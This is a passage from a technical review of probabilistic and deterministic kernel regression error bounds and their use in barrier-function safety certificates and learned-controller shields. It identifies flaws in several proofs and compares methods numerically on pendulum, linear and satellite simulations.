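Reed and colleagues use a deep kernel κ(ψ(x), ψ(x′)), where ψ is a neural network that they train to predict f and then keep fixed. For the linear system, ψ had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They trained it on 1,000 samples and then used 100 samples for the regression.

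If ψ(x) is close to f(x), the kernel treats two inputs as similar when f has similar values there, even if they are far apart. Each measurement is then informative about a larger part of the space, so σ_D falls. The prediction also averages over more measurements, which reduces the noise term. For the linear system, the Theorem 1 bound falls from 0.57 to 0.15, which is below the combined noise limit of 0.2 for the two outputs, while Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound only halves.

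The deep kernels had more data than the ordinary kernels in this comparison. They had 1,000 extra samples for the two small systems and 10,000 for the cars, whereas the ordinary kernels had only the 100 to 400 points used for prediction. The comparison is fair if the limit is the size of the matrix to be inverted, which is one of the reasons Reed and colleagues give for using deep kernels, but less fair if measurements are expensive.

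The deep-kernel bounds use the same B as the ordinary ones. A smaller σ_D helps only if the norm of f does not grow when the kernel changes.

### Where B comes from

Reed and colleagues argue that the norm under the deep kernel can be expected to be no larger. They rely on Proposition 2 of Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, an earlier paper that Lahijanian also co-wrote. It states that

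‖f‖ ≤ sup |f(x)| / √(inf κ(x, x′))

where the supremum and infimum run over the whole region. A kernel with a higher minimum would then allow a smaller B. In 50,000 random tests on the linear system, the lowest value was about 0.00000002 for the ordinary kernel and 0.12 or more for the deep one. The deep kernel had the higher minimum for the other three systems as well.

The proposition is false, because the size of a function puts no upper limit on its RKHS norm. Take the squared exponential kernel with length 1 on the interval from 0 to 1. Its minimum there is 0.61, so the proposition would limit the norm of every function between −1 and 1 to 1.28. But for any two inputs,

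|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(κ(x, x) + κ(x′, x′) − 2κ(x, x′))

and so a wave that goes from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.1 has a norm of at least 20. If the distance is 0.01, the norm is at least 200. Such waves exist in the space: a sine wave multiplied by a wide Gaussian bell is one (own derivation).

The error is in the last step of the proof. Jackson and colleagues start from a correct theorem, that ‖f‖ is the smallest c for which c²κ(x, x′) − f(x)f(x′) is itself a kernel. The difference is a kernel only if the sum Σ_i Σ_j b_i b_j (c²κ(x_i, x_j) − f(x_i)f(x_j)) is non-negative for all numbers b_i. They choose c so that each entry of the difference is non-negative, but the sum can still be negative because the products b_i b_j can be negative.

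Even a correct version would not support the argument for deep kernels, because a lower upper limit on the norm does not imply a lower norm. Suppose a network raises the kernel value between two inputs from 0.1 to 0.99, the value in the earlier example. The smallest possible norm falls from 1.35 to 1.00 if f equals 1 at both inputs, but rises from 1.5 to 14.1 if f equals 1 at one and −1 at the other (own calculation). A deep kernel therefore lowers the norm when the network brings together inputs with similar values of f, and raises it when those values differ. With length 1 and B = 10, two inputs whose network outputs are 0.01 apart violate the assumption if their true values differ by more than 0.1. If the outputs are identical and the true values differ at all, f is outside the space and no B is large enough.

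Reed and colleagues cite the proposition as a formal way to get B, but they obtained their values with a method from Hashimoto and colleagues, increased them, and checked in simulation that the bounds held. For the linear system with the ordinary kernel, the proposition would have given about 7,500 instead of 10 (own calculation). Reed and colleagues also chose the network sizes by checking when the bounds remained valid. This is possible in a simulation, where f is known, but not for an engineer with an unknown system.

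A further problem is that the linear system has infinite norm under the ordinary kernel, because the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel contains no linear or constant function except zero. For f(x) = x and length 1, the squared norm would be the sum of (2k + 1)!/(4ᵏ k!²) over k = 0, 1, 2, …, which begins 1 + 1.5 + 1.875 and diverges. No theorem could therefore give B = 10 as a bound on the norm of f itself. The value is still large enough in practice, because cutting off the corresponding power series after eleven terms in each variable gives a function with norm of about 4 that differs from f by less than 0.0001 throughout the test region, which no measurement could detect (own derivation).

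Other researchers regard B as the main obstacle to using such bounds. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that B can't currently be derived from ordinary engineering knowledge, and that values that were too low led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues proposed an algorithm whose safety depends instead on a limit on how steep f is, which engineers can more often estimate. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data and gives statistical guarantees for the estimate. Data alone can show that a value of B is too low, when c* exceeds B², but can't confirm that it is high enough, because f may oscillate between the measured inputs.

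### The network's training data

Theorem 1 requires weights that do not depend on the noise, but with a deep kernel the weights depend on the network, and therefore on the data used to train it. Reed and colleagues recommend training on a large set and predicting from "a small subset of the data", which suggests that the two sets overlap. They list the number of samples used for each step in their experiments, but do not say that the samples were separate.

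The network may learn some of the noise. Suppose that f is zero everywhere and that ψ reproduces the measured outputs exactly. Measurements with similar outputs then have similar errors, and the kernel groups them together. Averaging them keeps the error, whereas Theorem 1 requires the errors to cancel (own example). A network with a few hundred parameters can't memorise 1,000 samples, so the effect in the linear test was probably small, but the proof does not cover it. Using separate samples for the two steps would remove the problem and require only 100 extra measurements for this system. Theorem 2 does not require separate samples, provided that B is valid for the trained network.

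### Distance from the best possible bound

The tightest bound that the same assumptions permit is a better benchmark than the true error. In 2023, Scharnhorst, Maddalena and two colleagues showed how to compute this bound for noise with a hard limit, by finding the largest and smallest values at x among all functions with norm at most B that agree with every measurement to within σ_v. This is a convex optimisation problem whose number of variables is proportional to the number of measurements. Unlike c*, the answer depends on x, so a user has to solve the problem again for each input.

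In 2026, Lahr and colleagues compared this optimal bound with Theorem 2. They simulated a quadrotor flying in two dimensions and estimated its acceleration along two axes as a function of its tilt angle. The true functions were random members of an RKHS, scaled to have norm exactly B, which alone limited the acceleration to 10. Wind disturbed the measurements by up to 4.0 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Their method can use these separate limits, whereas Theorem 2 and the method of Scharnhorst and colleagues need a single limit for all directions, in this case 4.0.

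They measured the excess of each bound as a fraction:

(bound − optimal bound) / (bound without data − optimal bound)

The optimal bound here is the one that uses the directional limit. A value of 0 means that a method matches this bound, and 1 means that the measurements have not tightened the method's bound at all. The results are averages over 50 angles and both directions along each axis.

| Method | Excess, 100 measurements | Excess, 1,000 measurements | Mean time, 1,000 measurements |
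|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.05 s |
| Scharnhorst | 0.22 | 0.19 | 2.68 s |

Theorem 2 was the fastest method and the most conservative. With 100 measurements, its excess reached 2.09 at the worst point, so the bound there was looser than B alone, though a user could always use B instead. The 0.22 for Scharnhorst and colleagues comes entirely from the cruder noise limit, since their bound is optimal for that limit. About 0.48 of Theorem 2's 0.70 therefore comes from its formula, and the rest comes from ignoring the wind's direction (own calculation).

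The test was hard for Theorem 2 because adding a worst case for the noise to a worst case for the function loosens the bound most when the noise is large. The noise limit was 40% of what B allows without data, compared with 1% in the linear system of Reed and colleagues if κ(x, x) = 1. Lahr and colleagues set σ_n equal to the noise limit and found similar results at 0.001 and 1,000. They did not report results for values between a tenth and a fifth of the limit, the range that Reed and colleagues found best in their one-dimensional example.

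The formula in Theorem 2 is still much faster to compute. At these rates, 10,000 test points would take about 8 minutes with the formula and more than 7 hours with the optimal bound (own calculation).

### Few measurements and many

In *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025) compared deterministic and probabilistic bounds as the data grow, but they did not include Theorem 1. They drew random functions with norm 1 on the interval from 0 to 4 and took up to 1,000 measurements with noise never above 0.01. Their deterministic bound assumes only that the squared noise values from m measurements sum to at most m times 0.01². For the probabilistic bound, they used Abbasi-Yadkori's bound with the logarithm, at 99% confidence.

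The deterministic bound was much tighter than the probabilistic one when there were few measurements. With more measurements, the deterministic bound levelled off, while the probabilistic bound, which accounts for independent errors cancelling out, kept shrinking and eventually became tighter.

The levelling off comes from limiting the noise only through its sum of squares. In the example with 100 measurements at one input, suppose the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. A limit on the sum of squares leaves an uncertainty of about 0.08 on either side of the average, however many readings there are. The optimal bound for individually limited noise is much tighter, because each reading confines f(x) to within 0.1 of itself. The highest and lowest of 100 readings are typically 0.196 apart, so f(x) must lie in an interval only 0.004 wide. This gives ±0.002 with certainty, compared with ±0.047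 from Theorem 1 at 95% confidence and ±0.120 from Theorem 2 (own calculation).

Neither theorem gives this interval, because both centre the bound on a weighted average and do not use the extreme readings to rule out values. The gain depends on the noise coming close to its limit. If the errors never exceeded 0.05 and the user still assumed a limit of 0.1, the optimal interval would not shrink below ±0.05, and Theorem 1's bound would again be slightly tighter.

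## From error bounds to a safety certificate

An engineer usually needs to know whether a whole system stays safe, and a limit on the error of one prediction is only part of the answer. Reed and colleagues consider a system that moves in discrete steps,

x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + v

where x(k) is the state at step k, f is unknown and v is fresh bounded noise at every step. For a pendulum, the state consists of the angle and the angular velocity. The state begins in a given initial set, and the aim is to prove that it stays in a given safe set for N steps with high probability. Each training sample pairs a state with the state one step later, so the noise in the data is the noise of the motion itself.

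### Barrier functions

With a known f, a stochastic barrier function can supply the proof. This is a function b(x) of the state that meets four conditions for some numbers η and β between 0 and 1:

- b(x) ≥ 0 for every state
- b(x) ≤ η in the initial set
- b(x) ≥ 1 outside the safe set
- E[b(f(x) + v)] ≤ b(x) + β for every x in the safe set

The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least 1 − (η + Nβ).

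We can show this by freezing the state when it first leaves the safe set. The value of b starts at η or less and rises by at most β per step on average, so its average after N steps is at most η + Nβ. Since b is at least 1 in every run that has left the safe set and at least 0 in all others, the fraction of runs that have left is at most η + Nβ.

The simplest candidate is 0 inside the safe set and 1 outside. Its β is the largest probability of leaving in one step from any safe state, including states at the edge that the system may rarely reach. A function that rises gradually towards the edge does better, because a state that already has b = 0.6 can have a 60% chance of leaving without increasing β.

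### Intervals in place of f

The fourth condition contains f. Reed and colleagues divide the safe set into regions and let ε_q be the largest value of the error bound in region q. For every x in q, f(x) should then lie within ε_q of the prediction μ_D(x), separately for each state variable. They require the fourth condition to hold for every value in that interval, not just for f(x).

The prediction also varies within a region, so the set of possible next states is a box whose width comes from this variation and from the error bound. When the box overlaps several regions, the probability of moving into each one is known only to lie between a lower and an upper limit. Reed and colleagues find b with a method published in 2024 by Mazouz and colleagues, including Laurenti and Lahijanian. The method gives b a constant value in each region and uses linear programming to make β small under the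 least favourable probabilities within the limits.

Theorems 1 and 2 require only the noise limit σ_v, but computing the average in the fourth condition requires either the distribution of v or a worst case over all distributions within that limit. In the experiments, Reed and colleagues chose the distribution themselves.

The certificate involves two separate probabilities. The first comes from noise in the training data, which determines whether the intervals contain f. This is fixed once the data are collected. Theorem 1 guarantees that they do with a given confidence, and Theorem 2 guarantees it with certainty if the assumptions hold. The second comes from noise during operation, which determines whether the state leaves the safe set. The number 1 − (η + Nβ) accounts only for noise during operation, and it is a valid guarantee only if the intervals contain f.

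### The two certified systems

The first test system is the inverted pendulum from Gymnasium, a collection of simulated control tasks. A controller from a public leaderboard runs it. The noise is at most 0.1 degrees in the angle and 0.1 degrees per second in the velocity. In the safe set, the angle is within 0.5 radians of zero and the velocity is within 1.1 radians per second of zero. Reed and colleagues divided this set into 40 × 40 = 1,600 regions, and the pendulum starts in the four at the centre. They trained deep kernels on 50,000 samples and used 600 for the regression.

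The second system is linear, with four state variables and noise of at most 0.05. It is safe while every variable is between −0.7 and 0.7. Dividing each variable's range into seven gives 2,401 regions, and the state starts in the central one. The true system never leaves the safe set, because the next value of every variable is at most 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.68 in absolute value (own calculation). The correct safety probability is therefore 1 for any number of steps.

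Reed and colleagues report one-step certificates. The ten-step column applies the formula to the same η and β (own calculation).

| System and bound | One step | Ten steps | Time to find b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, Theorem 1 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 136 s |
| Pendulum, Theorem 2 | 0.923 | 0.23 | 147 s |
| Pendulum, Hashimoto | 0.499 | 0 | 2,979 s |
| 4D linear, Theorem 1 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 451 s |
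| 4D linear, Theorem 2 | 0.827 | 0 | 2,880 s |
| 4D linear, Hashimoto | 0.749 | 0 | 13,233 s |

Small differences in β have a large effect over many steps. Theorem 2 gives β = 0.077 for the pendulum, so its guarantee runs out at the thirteenth step. Theorem 1 gives 0.000001 for both η and β in both systems. η has this value in all six certificates, so the value is probably a floor in the solver rather than a measured risk. A barrier designed for ten steps could accept a higher η in return for a lower β, so ten-step values better than 0.23 and 0 may be possible. The bounds of Chowdhury and Gopalan and of Abbasi-Yadkori left no guarantee after three steps in either system.

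The search for b is faster with tighter bounds, probably because smaller boxes overlap fewer regions.

The pendulum comparison is somewhat unfair to the older bound by Hashimoto and colleagues. Because the noise there is so small, Reed and colleagues had to set σ_n above σ_v, and the older bound then has to be computed as if the noise were as large as σ_n. The version by Lahr and colleagues avoids this because σ_n can be chosen freely. If σ_n were twice σ_v, their version would reduce the factor in front of σ_D from 24.6 to 12.4 for 600 samples and B = 2 (own calculation).

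Reed and colleagues attach 95% confidence to the certificates from Theorem 1, with δ = 0.05. If that δ applies to each state variable separately, as their formula for the intervals suggests, then even at a single point they can have only 90% confidence that all intervals are right for the pendulum, and 80% for the linear system. Dividing δ among the variables would fix this with only a small increase in the noise factor, from 2.72 to 2.96 for two variables and 3.19 for four (own calculation).

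### One point or all points at once

A more serious problem is that the certificate needs the intervals to contain f at every point of every region for the engineer's one data set. For a fixed x, Theorem 1 only bounds the fraction of data sets that produce too large an error there. The data sets that fail can differ from one x to another.

Corollary 1 of the paper is meant to extend the bound to a whole region. It replaces the bound at each x with the largest bound in the region, and the proof uses the fact that a larger bound can't fail more often. This holds for each x separately, so the result is still pointwise. Teutsch and colleagues observe that the corollary is nonuniform "contrary to its name" and that the method therefore lacks the strong safety guarantees of a uniform bound.

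The gap can be large. Suppose f is zero, B is almost zero, and we take 100 measurements at each of 200 widely separated inputs, with noise that is σ_v or −σ_v with equal probability. At each input, the error exceeds the 95% bound in only 0.7% of data sets. But the 200 errors are independent, so at least one exceeds the bound in about 74% of data sets (own calculation).

The pendulum's intervals may still be correct. In the earlier simulations the bounds were several times the true error, so they could hold at many points at once. But a certificate is supposed to be a proof, and the stated confidence is unproved.

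Theorem 1 does support a weaker claim about the pendulum. The pendulum's controller is fixed in advance, so the states it passes through don't depend on the noise in the training data. At each of these states, both intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − 2δ, taken over both the data and the motion. Over N steps, the combined probability of staying safe is at least 1 − 2Nδ minus the average of η + Nβ over data sets. With δ = 0.05 and if the reported β is typical, this bound is about 0.90 for one step, lower than the 0.923 from Theorem 2. For ten steps it is zero. With δ = 0.0001, the 2Nδ term is only 0.002 over ten steps, but the noise factor rises to 4.45 (own derivation). The bound describes an average over data sets, so it doesn't give 95% confidence in the certificate from any one of them.

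### The repair by Teutsch and colleagues

Teutsch and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, make the probabilistic bound uniform. They lay an imaginary grid of Z points over the inputs, so fine that every x is within a distance ζ of a grid point. If each grid point may fail with probability δ/(2Z), the chance that any of them fails is at most δ/2. This is the union bound. They spend the other half of δ on limiting how much the noise term can change between x and the nearest grid point. For a fixed data set and noise within σ_v, the result is

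|μ_D(x) − f(x)| ≤ B √(σ_D²(x) − σ_n²‖W_x‖₂²) + σ_v ‖W_x‖₂ √(2 ln(4Z/δ)) + Δ

for all x at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The continuity term Δ shrinks with ζ. A finer grid lowers Δ and raises Z, but Z appears only inside a logarithm. A second version for noise of known variance uses Bernstein's inequality in the same way.

The derivation of Δ incorrectly bounds the eigenvalues of (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ by 1, when they can be as large as 1/σ_n². A finer grid compensates for this. In their one-dimensional test with 1,000 measurements and a noise limit of 0.1, the correction raises the noise factor by less than 2% (own calculation).

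A simpler method works when the noise is bounded. Teutsch and colleagues prove that the difference between the weight vectors at two inputs has length at most 1/(2σ_n) times the RKHS distance between the two kernel functions. The noise vector has length at most σ_v√m, so multiplying the two bounds gives a Δ that holds with certainty, which leaves all of δ for the grid (own derivation).

For the pendulum, the repair raises the noise factor from 2.72 to 4.85 if the union bound covers one point per region and two state variables. For the linear system, the factor becomes 5.07. However, one point per region is too coarse. With a kernel of length 1, κ(x, x) = 1 and σ_n close to σ_v, the simpler Δ is then about 0.37, nearly as large as the 0.5 radians between the upright position and the unsafe states. Reducing Δ to a tenth of the noise limit takes about 5 billion grid points, which raises the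 factor to 7.3. The grid is used only in the proof, so nobody has to compute predictions at those points. A network that stretches distances tenfold would raise the factor to 7.9 (own calculation).

The bound can still be useful with a factor of 7.3 if the weight is spread over many measurements. If 600 measurements had equal weights that sum to 1, the noise term would be 0.30σ_v, compared with σ_v in Theorem 2. Using the smaller of the two bounds at each point would keep the intervals no wider than those of Theorem 2, so the repaired one-step certificate for the pendulum would be at least 0.923. A new calculation with the wider intervals of the repaired bound would be needed to determine whether the certificate stays near 0.999 (own deduction).

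Certificates from Theorem 2 need no correction, because its bound holds at all points simultaneously. The values 0.923 and 0.827 remain valid if B and the noise limit are correct.

### Tests of the uniform bound

Teutsch and colleagues compared their bound with two other uniform bounds, one by Abbasi-Yadkori and one by Fiedler and colleagues. They drew up to 1,000 random inputs in one, two or three dimensions, with B = 5, δ = 0.001 and noise limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The standard deviation of the noise was a fifth of its limit. Averaged over 100 runs, their bound was tighter than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting with a squared exponential kernel, and the advantage grew with the number of dimensions. The bound of Fiedler and colleagues was up to 7.5% smaller than theirs with few measurements, but it soon became larger because its noise factor grows with the square root of the number of measurements.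 The Bernstein version helped mainly in one dimension with many measurements. Changing the grid spacing had little effect as long as Δ was small.

The advantage over Abbasi-Yadkori is probably overstated. The formula that Teutsch and colleagues print for his bound doubles the log-determinant, which makes the noise part up to 1.41 times too large. For the one-dimensional test with 1,000 measurements and a noise limit of 0.1, the correct noise factor near the data is roughly 12 instead of 16.5. The new bound has a factor of about 9.1, so it would still be tighter there, but by a smaller margin. This is my own estimate and assumes that the simulations used the printed formula.

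They also tested the bounds in a control task. A one-dimensional system had a known part and an unknown part, exp(−x²) sin(10x), and the controller had to find the input that minimized an objective while provably keeping the next state above a limit. They measured the share of 1,000 test states at which such an input existed. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound gave the lowest share. The bound of Fiedler and colleagues beat the new bound by at most 1.1% when there were few measurements. The new bound was best when there were many, and its objective value was then close to that of a controller with a perfect model.

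### Shields for learned controllers

Reed and Lahijanian (2024) later used Theorem 1 in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* for a harder task, in which the learned model also influences what the system does. They construct shields for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A shield lists the permitted actions for every region of states. When the controller proposes an action that is not on the list, the shield replaces it with one that is.

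To make the list, they use a deep kernel to learn the motion under each action, then compute lower and upper limits on the probability of moving from one region to another. An algorithm then removes actions until the worst-case probability of breaking the safety rule is below a threshold, 5% in their examples. It keeps as many actions as possible, so that the shield interferes little with the controller's task.

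Reed and Lahijanian explicitly step from one point to all points here. They restate Theorem 1 for a single x, define the worst error anywhere in a region, and assert that this worst error stays below ε_q with probability 1 − δ. Theorem 1 doesn't imply that. The argument about a fixed controller doesn't help either, because the shield uses the learned model to pick actions and so tends to admit those that look safe because of noise in the data. If 35 actions are all dangerous and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing safe, at least one appears safe in 83% of data sets (own calculation).

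They also combine the two probabilities that the barrier certificates keep separate. Each transition probability includes the chance that the interval is wrong, so with n state variables the upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe region in one step is at least 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, whatever the action. Over unlimited time, the upper limit on the probability of failure rises to 1. A guarantee for all time therefore needs intervals that hold with certainty, such as those of Theorem 2 (own deduction).

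The shields worked well in simulation. The first test used a system with two state variables that had to stay inside a square, and a million runs of 1,000 steps each, from random starts, produced no violations. The larger test used an Earth-observing satellite in Basilisk, a spacecraft simulator approved for flight use. The satellite could point at the sun, send data down, slow its reaction wheels or photograph one of 32 targets. Six variables, including battery power and wheel speed, described its safety, and the data consisted of 125,000 samples per action. Dividing the states into 51,450 regions and computing the transition limits took 17 hours. Computing the shield itself took less than five minutes.

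They then simulated 1,000 satellites on random low orbits for ten orbits, with actions chosen at random. Without the shield, every satellite failed well before the end, typically by running out of power. With it, all 1,000 stayed safe. If the runs are independent, the failure rate with the shield is below 0.3% at 95% confidence (own calculation). The simulated flights lasted about 15 hours, but the formal guarantee covers only two one-minute steps, and only for the 59.6% of regions where the algorithm could verify it. When they required safety at all times, the algorithm found no safe action in any region. They suspect the cause is their simplified description of the satellite, which includes the wheels' speeds but not their direction. By the formula above, any δ greater than zero would produce the same result.
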